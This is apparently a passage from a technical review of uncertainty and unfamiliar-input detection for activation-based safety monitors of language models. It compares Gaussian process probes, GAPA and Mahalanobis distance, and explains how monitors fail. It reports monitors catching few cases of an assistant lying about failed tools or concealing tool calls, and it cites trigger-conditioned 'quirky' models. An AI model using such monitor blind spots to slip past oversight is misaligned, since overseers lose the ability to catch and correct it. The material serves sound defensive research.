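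k(h, h′) = c² exp(−‖h − h′‖² / (2ℓ²))

Here c² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the influence of an observation fades. The table compares the two kernels after the same 100 observations at (1, 0), with q, r, c and ℓ all equal to 1:

| Input | Variance, linear kernel | Variance, RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| (3, 0) | 0.09 | 0.98 |
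| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.87 |
| (10, 0) | 0.99 | 1 |
| (0, 10) | 100 | 1 |

With the RBF kernel, the variance and the mean prediction both return to their prior values away from the data in every direction. For a classifier, the prior mean usually corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Hein and colleagues proved that classifiers built from radial basis functions behave this way. The drawback is that the variance saturates, so points ten units and a thousand units away both get a variance of 1, whereas the linear kernel still gives (0, 1) and (0, 10) different variances.

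### The length scale in high dimensions

In two dimensions, a length scale of 1 worked well. In 4,096 dimensions it would make every input look unfamiliar. If the entries are independent with variance 1, two random familiar examples lie about √8,192, or 90.5, apart, and almost no pair is much closer or further than that. The table shows the kernel between two such examples, with c = 1:

| Length scale | Kernel between two typical examples |
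|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁹ |
| 30 | 0.01 |
| 90.5 | 0.61 |
| 905 | 0.995 |

At a length scale of 1, no training example influences a new familiar input, so the variance is 1 everywhere except almost exactly on the training data. At a length scale of 905, an input has to be extremely far away before the variance rises much. Useful length scales are around the typical distance between examples. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) therefore set the length scale ℓ to the median distance between pairs of training inputs, estimated from a million random pairs.

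Even then, familiar inputs do not get a variance near 0. With 500 training examples, a length scale of 90.5 and very little noise, a new familiar input has a variance of about 0.39. An input 10% further from every training example has a variance of 0.51, and one twice as far has 0.97. A developer should therefore compare an input's variance with the variances of held-out familiar inputs. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and makes close neighbours more common than in this calculation.

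A more principled way to choose a length scale, or the prior and noise variances, is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the training labels before training, averaged over all the functions in its prior. The marginal likelihood is low when the kernel is too rigid to produce the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other sets of labels.

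### Gaussian Process Probes

Wang and colleagues' Gaussian Process Probe (GPP) is designed for the activations of frozen models. It uses a fixed kernel and needs few labelled examples. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a prior for the probability that any given activation has a positive label. GPP uses the distribution Beta(ε, ε). If ε is below 1, the probability is likely to be near 0 or 1, which suits a clear-cut concept. If ε is 1, all probabilities are equally likely, and if it is above 1, values near 0.5 are favoured.
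2. Replace the Beta distribution with two latent functions, f₁ for positive evidence and f₂ for negative evidence. Each is a Gaussian process with mean ln ε − v/2 and variance v = ln(1/ε + 1). The probability is σ(f), where f = f₁ − f₂.
3. Convert each label into two observations. A positive label should change the prior to Beta(ε + s, ε), where s is the strength of one example. GPP imitates this with a precise, high observation of f₁ and a vague observation of f₂ at its prior mean. A negative label does the reverse.
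4. Use the kernel to spread this evidence to other activations, with the same variance formula as before.
5. Compute three outputs from the resulting distribution of probabilities.

Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and s = 5. Both latent functions then start with mean −3.5 and variance 2.4. A harmful example acts as an observation that f₁ is 1.5, with a noise variance of 0.18, and that f₂ is −3.5, with a noise variance of 2.4.

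The judged probability is the mean of the probe's distribution over probabilities and serves as the verdict score. Alea is the expected entropy from the earlier decomposition, so it measures how ambiguous the label is. Episteme measures the probe's confidence in its probability estimate. It is the negative entropy of the same distribution over probabilities, so it is high when that distribution is narrow.

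The following table applies these formulas to four small training sets. The angles are between the new activation and the training examples, after a small adjustment that GPP makes to both:

| Training examples | Judged probability | Variance of f | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| One harmful, at 60° | 0.81 | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| One harmful, at 0° | 0.98 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.08 |
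| One harmful and one harmless, both at 0° | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

An ordinary probe could output 0.5 both when it has no evidence and when its evidence conflicts. GPP distinguishes these cases because the variance of f is 4.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second.

Wang and colleagues' results for the olive follow the same pattern:

| Question about the olive | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
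|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a fruit? | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Is it a "blicket"? | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Alea for the fruit question is close to its maximum of 0.69, and the high episteme shows that the probe has plenty of evidence that the category is fuzzy.

Episteme depends on more than coverage. In the calculated table, it is higher for one example at 60° than for two conflicting examples at the same activation, because a distribution over probabilities gets narrower as it is pushed towards 0 or 1. The variance of f ranks these cases the other way round, which is better for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues use this variance for that purpose and found it less sensitive to the choice of prior. It also takes less computation.

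They also tested whether GPP detects ambiguity by randomly flipping half of the positive labels for simple images, so that the correct probability for an originally positive image was 0.5. GPP's judged probabilities gathered around 0.5 as its episteme rose. An ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on resampled data, gave extreme probabilities once it had eight or more examples. The ensemble's episteme was also higher with two examples than with more, although episteme should rise as examples are added.

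### Angle without length

GPP's kernel is a scaled cosine similarity. It first appends a 1 to each activation, to make room for a constant term, and then measures the angle between the results:

k(h, h′) = v(h·h′ + 1) / (√(‖h‖² + 1) √(‖h′‖² + 1))

This is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression on activations scaled to the same length. The typical harmful example at (2, 0) has a cosine of 0.06 with the distant input at (2, 40), so it provides almost no information about that input, and GPP would treat the input as unfamiliar. The example's cosine with (6, 0) is 0.96, so GPP would treat that input as familiar. The appended 1 matters even less for long activations, such as (10, 0) and (30, 0), which have a cosine of 0.998.

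Because GPP ignores an activation's length, its confidence cannot grow without limit as the activation gets longer, and differences in length unrelated to the concept do not affect it. But GPP will not detect an input that is unusual only because its activation is very long. The kernel also extrapolates to the opposite direction, as the linear kernel did at (−1, 0). After one harmful example, GPP would give an activation pointing the opposite way a judged probability of about 0.02, with a low variance, even though it had never seen a harmless example.

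### Gaussian Process Activations

Bergna and colleagues add uncertainty estimates to a trained network without changing its predictions. Their method, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), works on a layer's nonlinearity, a fixed function φ, such as ReLU, that the layer applies to each number it computes.

To set up GAPA, the developer runs the training data through the network once and stores the vectors that enter the nonlinearity φ at the chosen layer. This requires no labels. GAPA then treats each neuron's output as a Gaussian process with φ as its prior mean. The observations are the neuron's actual outputs on the stored vectors, so they equal the prior mean at those points. The posterior mean is the prior mean plus a correction based on the differences between the observations and the prior mean. Because these differences are all zero, the posterior mean is exactly φ for every input,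 and the network's predictions stay the same.

The variance does not depend on the prior mean, so it behaves as it would in any Gaussian process. With GAPA's RBF kernel, the variance grows as an input moves away from the stored vectors. Conditioning on millions of vectors would be too slow, so Bergna and colleagues compress them into a smaller set of cluster centres and use only the 50 centres nearest to each new input. Leaving out observations cannot reduce the variance of a Gaussian process whose settings are fixed, so using only the nearest 50 gives at least as much uncertainty as using all the centres.

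GAPA then passes the variance forward through the network. If we treat the neurons' errors as independent, a linear layer with weights Wᵢⱼ turns input variances vⱼ into output variances Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²vⱼ. A later nonlinearity multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs, so the variance there becomes 0 under this approximation. If a later layer also uses GAPA, it adds its own variance to the incoming variance.

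Suppose GAPA supplies the input to the earlier linear probe, and the first entry has a prior standard deviation of 2. Far from the stored vectors, the variance of the logit is 1.5² × 2² = 9. Under the earlier averaging formula, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.80 at (2, 40) and from 0.9999 to 0.99 at (6, 0). Neither score falls to 0.5, because GAPA preserves the original logit and the variance it adds has an upper limit. As with the Laplace approximation, the operator would need to monitor the variance itself.

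In this example, the unusual second entry at (2, 40) raises the uncertainty of the first neuron because the kernel uses the distance between whole vectors. An earlier version of the method, described in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2025), gave each neuron a Gaussian process that depended only on that neuron's own value. An unusual combination of individually ordinary values would therefore look familiar.

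The stored vectors determine which inputs count as familiar. In a test on the language model Llama-3.2-3B, Bergna and colleagues stored vectors from Wikipedia articles and treated general web text as unfamiliar, although they note that the model had probably seen similar text. A monitor's developer should store activations from the monitor's own training set. The same test included a last-layer Laplace approximation, which did no better than chance because its estimated curvature was close to 0. This may be an extreme case of confident predictions carrying almost no weight in the posterior.

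### Uncertainty about the base model's answer

Some Bayesian work on activations estimates the language model's uncertainty about its answer, not the monitor's uncertainty about its verdict. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* uses Bayesian linear regression to predict how each entry of the activation changes from one layer to the next, given the whole activation at the earlier layer. It fits one set of regressions to questions the language model answered correctly and another to questions it got wrong. For a new question, it computes how probable the actual changes are under each set and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A final regression uses only a few of these log ratios to estimate whether the answer is right.

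The method predicted whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct with an AUROC of 0.829 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.650 for the model's own confidence in its answer. But a similar final regression on the raw activations also scored 0.829, and on Llama-3.1-8B the method scored 0.812 and the raw-activation regression 0.811. The layer-to-layer models therefore added almost nothing to what the activations already provided. The paper's strong results on open-ended questions came from an ordinary sparse probe, so they are not evidence for the Bayesian part.

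*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) also concerns the base model. It splits the variance of the model's activations into aleatoric and epistemic parts, where the epistemic part is the variance across plausible settings of the model's parameters. A monitor's epistemic uncertainty is instead about the probe's parameters, and it can be large even when the base model's parameters are almost fully determined.

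Bayesian methods can also test hypotheses about the shape that activations form. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, fitted named shapes to the activations of three language models during arithmetic and compared their marginal likelihoods. Wherever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was a torus or a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value). The method does not flag unfamiliar inputs, but the finding matters for the choice of kernel. If familiar activations lie on a curved surface, a point in the hollow middle can be a short straight-line distance from many of them and still be unlike any of them. A kernel with a long length scale would make such a point look familiar.

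### What the variance shares with Mahalanobis distance

Bayesian linear regression and Mahalanobis distance rest on nearly the same calculation. Suppose there are n training activations with mean μ and covariance C, and the probe has a constant term with no penalty. The epistemic variance at h is then

(r/n) [1 + (h − μ)ᵀ(C + (r/nq)I)⁻¹(h − μ)]

The product after the 1 is a squared Mahalanobis distance, with a small amount added to the variance in every direction. The prior therefore acts as shrinkage. In directions where the training data have no variance, the probe's variance is q times the squared distance. Young's formula for ensembles with random starting weights has the same form. In both cases the developer's settings determine the size of the uncertainty, but the assumption is at least explicit in a Bayesian probe.

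This formula does not include the labels, so two monitors trained on the same prompts, one for fraud and one for cyberattacks, would have identical epistemic variance on every input if they used the same r and q. For a fixed linear kernel, Bayesian variance therefore ranks inputs in the same order as a regularised Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean.

Labels can still affect the variance by helping to choose the kernel and the noise level, for example through the marginal likelihood. One variant of the 2025 version of GAPA set its kernel from simple statistics of the activations, and the other learned it from labels. On a dataset of taxi journeys, learning from labels reduced the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly the predicted distributions fit, from 3.67 to 3.27. The improvement was much smaller on two other datasets.

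In classification, labels also affect the variance directly, through the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the Laplace approximation and through the noise terms in GPP. With GPP's settings, two harmful examples at the same activation leave f with a variance of 0.89 there, while one harmful and one harmless example leave only 0.31. The variance is higher when the labels agree because they push the probability towards 1, where very different values of f give almost the same probability. Conflicting labels keep the probability near 0.5, where f is well determined.

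GPP's variance resembles Mahalanobis distance, as Wang and colleagues note. They argue that the variance measures similarity between function values, while Mahalanobis distance measures similarity between activations. But GPP's kernel computes the similarity of function values from the activations alone, so the distinction matters less than it seems.

The class-conditional Mahalanobis score uses labels more directly, because it gives each class its own mean. In the earlier example with clusters around (2, 0) and (−2, 0), it placed the empty point at (0, 0) four standard deviations from both class means. A Bayesian linear probe has its lowest variance at that point, which is the overall mean. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a length scale of 1 would flag the point without using any labels, with a variance of about 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

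## Which methods detect unfamiliar inputs best when tested side by side?

No method has consistently performed best. Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA) ranked at or near the top on small images, while Mahalanobis distance helped most with safety classifiers. Each comparison leaves out some of the main methods, and no published study seems to have compared distance scores, ensembles and Bayesian methods on an activation monitor for harmful requests.

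### Photographs against random noise

Wang and colleagues tested their Gaussian Process Probe (GPP) on the activations of frozen image networks. They compared it with Mahalanobis distance, distance to nearest neighbours, the confidence of a single linear probe, and the variance among 100 linear probes trained on resampled data.

One test used 1,024 familiar and 1,024 unfamiliar computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. The other used photographs and two networks, ResNet-50 and CoCa. For each of ten pairs of animal groups, such as dogs and snakes, the probe received labelled photographs. The test then measured how well each score separated 128 new photographs of the same animals from 128 unfamiliar images.

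GPP did about as well as the best rival on every task, though it was not always the best, and it needed few examples. Mahalanobis distance did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because there were fewer examples than activation entries, a problem that shrinkage might have reduced.

These results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on realistic traffic, because every unfamiliar image was uniform random noise. For a language model, the equivalent would be a string of random characters. A score could detect such strings perfectly and still miss a new language or a new kind of harm. Wang and colleagues did not test more realistic cases, such as giving an image of a lorry to a probe trained on dogs and cats.

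The 100 resampled probes were also overconfident with few observations, as the earlier test with flipped labels showed.

### Digits against clothing

Bergna and colleagues compared GAPA with a wider range of methods. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar inputs. They then swapped the two datasets. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods, with mutual information as the score. The ordinary network has no mutual information, so its row uses the entropy of its predictions.

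| Method | Digits familiar | Clothing familiar | Test time for digits (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.919 | 0.846 | 1.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.924 | 0.716 | 4.6 |
| Laplace over all weights, factorised | 0.971 | 0.970 | 2.9 |
| Feature density | 0.919 | 0.983 | 8.2 |
| GPP | 0.904 | 0.962 | 23,500 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.962 | 0.938 | 11.9 |
| GAPA, faster version | 0.976 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
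| GAPA, slower version | 0.983 | 0.997 | 8.9 |

GAPA came first in both directions, but when the researchers used entropy as the score for every method, Laplace over all weights was slightly ahead of GAPA on digits (0.971 against 0.969). It is less clear which method came second on clothing, because the main results list 0.983 for feature density, while an appendix table lists the same figure for the deep ensemble.

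The comparison is probably unfair to GPP. Wang and colleagues detect unfamiliar inputs with the variance of GPP's latent function, but Bergna and colleagues did not use it. GPP's running time of six and a half hours also looks like an implementation problem or a misprint, because GPP took a tenth as long when the familiar collection was clothing, which is the same size. GPP's kernel also makes it equivalent to Bayesian linear regression, so each new image should need only a small matrix calculation once the weights are fitted.

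The choice of layer mattered more than many of the differences between methods. When clothing was the familiar collection, GAPA's AUROC using the entropy score was 0.870 at the network's first layer and 0.973 at its last.

### Small gains at very different costs

For a harder test, Bergna and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. The strongest rival was VaLLA, a variational version of the Laplace approximation:

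| Network | Ordinary network | GAPA | VaLLA | GAPA test time | VaLLA test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.876 | 0.907 | 0.940 | 1.3 s | 124 s |
| ResNet-32 | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.933 | 2.1 s | 199 s |
| ResNet-44 | 0.885 | 0.931 | 0.928 | 2.9 s | 273 s |
| ResNet-56 | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.960 | 3.3 s | 364 s |

VaLLA detected house numbers slightly better than GAPA on three of the four networks but took about a hundred times as long. On ResNet-56, it also needed more than seven hours of preparation, while GAPA needed ten seconds. SNGP, which uses a Gaussian process as the network's output layer, was about as fast as GAPA on ResNet-56 and scored 0.940.

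This test is good evidence that GAPA offers a better trade-off than other Bayesian methods. It did not include deep ensembles, Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours, so it can't show whether a simple distance score would have done as well.

### Wikipedia against the web

Bergna and colleagues tested whether GAPA, applied to the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B, could tell new Wikipedia passages from general web text. Each passage was 96 tokens long, and they removed formatting that would have revealed the source. Each passage's score was the mutual information averaged over its token predictions.

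Last-layer Laplace performed at chance in this test. A stronger baseline used the entropy of the language model's own predictions, after dividing its output scores by the constant that gave the best result on the test data. An operator couldn't choose the constant this way in practice, so the result is an upper limit on what rescaling can achieve. GAPA beat this limit once it stored about 1,000 cluster centres. GAPA worked best in the later layers, and its performance dipped in the middle layers.

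These results are partly encouraging for building safety monitors, because a Gaussian process score can run on a language model with three billion parameters and detect a moderate change in the source of the text without any examples of the new source. The score also captures information that the model's output confidence lacks.

But the experiment contained no monitor, so it could not measure how accurate one would be on unfamiliar inputs. A monitor trained on Wikipedia might work well on web pages, as the film-review classifier did on Yelp reviews. The experiment also did not test for harm. A harmful request written in the style of an encyclopaedia might look familiar, and millions of harmless web pages would look new. The experiment could easily have included Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, since both can use the same stored activations.

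### The same scenes from a different collection

Detection is much harder when the new inputs belong to the same classes as the old ones. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a ResNet-18 network to classify aerial photographs from one collection and tested it on another, using only classes found in both. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, a large enough drop that an operator would have wanted a warning.

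Six unfamiliarity scores had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Mahalanobis distance had the highest, at 0.773, compared with 0.724 for ordinary softmax confidence. But at 95% detection, its false positive rate was 85%, slightly worse than the 83% for softmax confidence. On the usual reading of these figures, catching nearly all the new photographs would require flagging most of the familiar ones too.

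The low AUROCs may be less serious than they look. The network still classified 84% of the new photographs correctly. A score that flagged only the other 16% would have had a poor AUROC in this test, but it would have been very useful for catching the network's errors. Almansour and Tonguz did not report whether the scores were higher for misclassified photographs.

### Two ways of answering a question

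Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared detectors on language-model activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another group, such as Bob. The detectors received only easy questions with names from Alice's group. They then had to separate the two groups on harder questions with new names.

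Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with that around its neighbours, did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. A normalising flow, which is a more elaborate density model, reached only 0.581 on Llama when the researchers used its density directly.

The type of question made a much bigger difference. On Llama, the mean AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 for arithmetic, but 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for questions about sentiment. Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor also succeeded and failed on the same datasets and layers, with a correlation of 0.97, so an operator would gain little by running both.

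### New kinds of misbehaviour

The closest comparison for safety monitoring comes from the fine-tuned safety classifiers of Feng and colleagues. The table sets the results already described for Mahalanobis distance beside those for other methods, all on Gemma 2 9B. Thresholds again flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, and the detection rates are averages over the seven new kinds of misbehaviour:

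| Method | New misbehaviour caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest score from five classifiers | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Classifier and perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Classifier and Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Classifier, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Mahalanobis distance helped more than perplexity on five of the six base models in the study. With Gemma 2 9B, it caught only slightly more misbehaviour than perplexity did, but raised far more false alarms on Swahili. All five methods did far worse than their averages on some kinds of misbehaviour, catching at most 9% of cases in which the assistant lied about a failed tool, concealed a tool call or wrote insecure code.

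The benefit of adding Mahalanobis distance also depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. Adding it raised average detection (including familiar misbehaviour) from 44.1% to 56.3% when the threshold flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% when it flagged 0.5%.

The five classifiers gave highly correlated scores, so the ensemble behaved much like a single classifier, though it was slightly better on Qwen2.5 7B. Feng and colleagues used the highest of the five scores and never measured how much the scores disagreed, so the experiment does not show whether disagreement would have detected the new conversations.

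Other safety studies compare methods within one family or a few simple scores. *AdaptiveGuard* tested four scores on 1,050 unfamiliar and 954 familiar prompts and found Mahalanobis distance the most effective. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance, Gaussian mixtures and one-class classifiers as baselines on the same activations. These baselines learn what safe text looks like and flag departures from it as signs of harm, so they don't measure whether a separate monitor is extrapolating.

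### Costs and evidence compared

The large differences in speed on image benchmarks matter less for an activation monitor. For an activation with 4,096 entries, Mahalanobis distance takes about 17 million multiplications. An 8-billion-parameter language model needs roughly 8 billion for each token, so scoring every token would add only about 0.2% to the computation. Software can affect speed more than the number of multiplications does. On ResNet-18, Almansour and Tonguz measured 3.7 milliseconds per image for Mahalanobis distance and 0.15 for the fastest score, although the model's final activations have only 512 entries.

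Bergna and colleagues acknowledge that memory can be a bigger problem for GAPA. Storing 100,000 cluster centres with 4,096 entries each takes about 1.6 gigabytes at standard precision. A monitor with 500 training examples would need far less.

The cost column below assumes 4,096 entries, 500 training examples and one score per prompt. The figures are approximate numbers of multiplications, beyond those of the base model:

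| Method | Data needed | Cost per input | Strongest evidence | Weakest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Training activations, with shrinkage if there are few | 17 million | Raised detection of new misbehaviour from 31.3% to 38.1% for Feng and colleagues | Flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili in the same study |
| Nearest neighbours | Training activations | 2 million | Beat every ensemble in the image tests of Gillis, Spadon and colleagues | Lower AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on news articles (0.80 against 0.88) for Hofmann and colleagues |
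| Five resampled probes | Labelled activations | 20,000 | The best ensemble of linear classifiers matched one network's confidence in the tests of Gillis, Spadon and colleagues | Wang and colleagues found resampled probes overconfident with few examples |
| Five whole models | Labelled inputs and five training runs | Four extra models | AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.938 on digits and clothing for Bergna and colleagues | No gain on Gemma 2 9B for Feng and colleagues, who did not measure disagreement |
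| Last-layer Laplace | Labelled activations | 17 million | AUROC of 0.934 on ResNet-56, against 0.924 for the ordinary network | At chance on Wikipedia against web text |
| GPP | A few labelled activations | 2 million | On a par with the best rival on every noise task | No realistic unfamiliar inputs in those tasks |
| GAPA | Unlabelled activations, often thousands | 2 million, plus passing variances through later layers | AUROC of 0.953 on ResNet-56 in 3.3 seconds | No direct comparison with Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours |

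Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours is a sensible default for a first monitor. Both are simple and take little compute, and the more complex methods have not yet outperformed them on safety data.

### The missing experiment

Almost all these tests measure whether a score can recognise new data, not whether it predicts the monitor's own errors. A score can do the first well and the second poorly. Suppose a score gives one value to 1,000 familiar inputs and a higher value to 1,000 unfamiliar ones, so it separates the two groups perfectly. The monitor is wrong on 5% of the familiar inputs. If it is wrong on 40% of the unfamiliar ones, the score predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.75. If it is wrong on only 6% of them, the AUROC is 0.52, barely better than chance.

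*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) runs a similar error test in biology, on 75 predictions about the effects of altering genes. Setting aside the half with the largest predicted effects reduced the average error on the rest by 38%. Choosing which predictions to set aside by ensemble variance or distance to neighbours helped less, and using Mahalanobis distance could increase the average error. The sample is small and the field is very different, but the result shows why these methods need to be compared with a simple baseline such as predicted effect size.

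A distance score may not even show how far to trust its own judgement that an input is unfamiliar. In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much a detector's score would change if its developer had collected a different sample of familiar data. For a simple distance to the nearest class mean, the standard deviation of this change is approximately

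s / √n

where s is the spread of the nearest class in the input's direction and n is the number of examples in that class. Very unfamiliar images tended to lie in directions where the class varied little, so their scores were stable. Nine of 11 common scores, including Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, therefore tended to be lower where the detector was less stable. Setting aside the inputs with the highest values of such a score left less stable judgements than setting aside inputs at random. Stability isn't correctness, however, and a detector can be consistently wrong.

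Research on language models' factual errors offers a better template. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compares density-based probes with other designs in five training settings, ranging from data similar to the test set to a single dataset for a different task. These probes predict whether the language model's answer is wrong, but researchers could run the same comparison for a monitor's verdicts. Simple methods should be included, since the non-Bayesian Gaussian models in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* also clearly beat the language model's own confidence.

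The missing experiment could have five steps:

1. Train one probe for harmful requests on a frozen language model, with harmful and harmless examples matched for topic and style.
2. Fit every unfamiliarity score to the same training activations, and set thresholds on held-out familiar prompts.
3. Collect several unfamiliar test sets, such as prompts in a new language, long documents and a new kind of harm. Each set should contain both harmful and harmless prompts.
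4. Within each set, measure how well each score separates the probe's wrong verdicts from its right ones, counting missed harm and false alarms separately.
5. Test whether each score improves on the probe's own confidence.

Measuring within each set matters because a score could otherwise do well just by separating the set with the most errors from the others. The six outside collections that McKenzie and colleagues used for their high-stakes probes contain labelled examples of both classes, so researchers could run a version of this experiment for high-stakes situations without collecting new text.

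## Can a monitor be wrong on an input that looks familiar?

A monitor can misclassify an input with high confidence even when its unfamiliarity score rates the input as ordinary. This happens when the feature that makes the input unusual is missing from the activations or too faint to change the score much. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures follow from what the usual methods measure, so better scoring rules won't remove them.

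An operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but monitors measure this only indirectly. A distance score measures how far the input's activation lies from the training activations, a classifier's confidence reflects how clearly one of its labels applies, and a density model estimates how common such inputs are in the training data. These measures usually change when inputs become unfamiliar, but not always. For example, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then tested it on dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

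### Overlapping features

A network can classify planes, cats and trucks without learning to tell cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these three classes to 95% accuracy, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features were very close to the cats'.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap in larger networks. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups using labeled examples of both. Even with these labels, which an operator wouldn't have in advance, the classifier made many errors on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That claim is a little too strong, because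 the classifier was linear. A distance score can separate unfamiliar inputs that lie on both sides of the familiar ones, even though a linear classifier can't.

Overlap is probably a smaller problem for activation monitors than for the network that confused dogs with cats. The base model's training was much broader than the monitor's, so it likely represents many distinctions that the monitor's training set lacks. Li and colleagues found that overlap shrinks slowly as networks and their training data grow. Even their largest network, trained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error of over 5% on the hardest collection.

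Fine-tuning the base model on the monitor's own labels could bring the problem back. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a network trained together with a Gaussian process can map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, which makes the Gaussian process confident on both. But Feng and colleagues' distance scores worked better after fine-tuning, so this risk doesn't always outweigh the benefits.

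### Irrelevant features

Even if the activations contain the right feature, variation in thousands of others can hide it. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent entries, and an unfamiliar input differs from familiar ones in only one entry, which is five standard deviations from the mean. That entry adds 25 to the input's squared Mahalanobis distance. But the squared distance of familiar inputs averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 90, so the AUROC is only 0.58. If the developer knew which 32 entries to keep, the AUROC would be about 0.95.

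Li and colleagues measured this effect on the ImageNet networks. They computed principal components from familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept however many components gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points (out of 100) on average. However, the components that helped detect one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on two others. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount irrelevant directions, gave little or no improvement on the transformer networks.

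This objection applies fully to activation monitors. A richer base model gives the monitor more features that could reveal that an input is unfamiliar, but also more features that are irrelevant to any given unfamiliar input.

### Uncertain labels and dense regions

A classifier's confidence is an unreliable measure of whether an input is familiar. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and low confidence is appropriate. These photographs are familiar, but confidence scores separated them from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures caused the opposite error. They belonged to none of the classes, but their confidence scores were indistinguishable from those of familiar photographs.

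Li and colleagues found the same weakness in text. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and it was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs. They then gave it pairs based on image captions. With thresholds that passed 95% of familiar pairs, the confidence scores missed 95–96% of the new ones, no better than flagging pairs at random. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the scores missed 83–88% according to the detailed results, although the main text gives a figure above 92%.

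Density seems closer to what the operator wants, but it supplies only half of the necessary comparison. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar data centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct density model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left ranks higher values as more unfamiliar and reaches 0.92. The wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar data happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86. The example shows that the best way to rank inputs depends on what the unfamiliar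 data look like, not that density models are useless.

A better density model was also worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs on real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, as Mahalanobis distance does, and then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did, the model's fit to familiar images got steadily worse, but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones steadily rose.

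How unusual an input looks also depends on how finely the model distinguishes categories. If a training set contains equally many examples of each of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, a model that distinguishes breeds rates them all as equally common. If dogs and cats are instead equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so every dog looks more unusual than every cat, which doesn't help someone looking for other animals. Looking for typical inputs instead of dense regions, as T3 does, requires a similar choice about what to measure. The point at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has a highly atypical length, but the average of its entries is typical.

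### Does more data remove the uncertainty?

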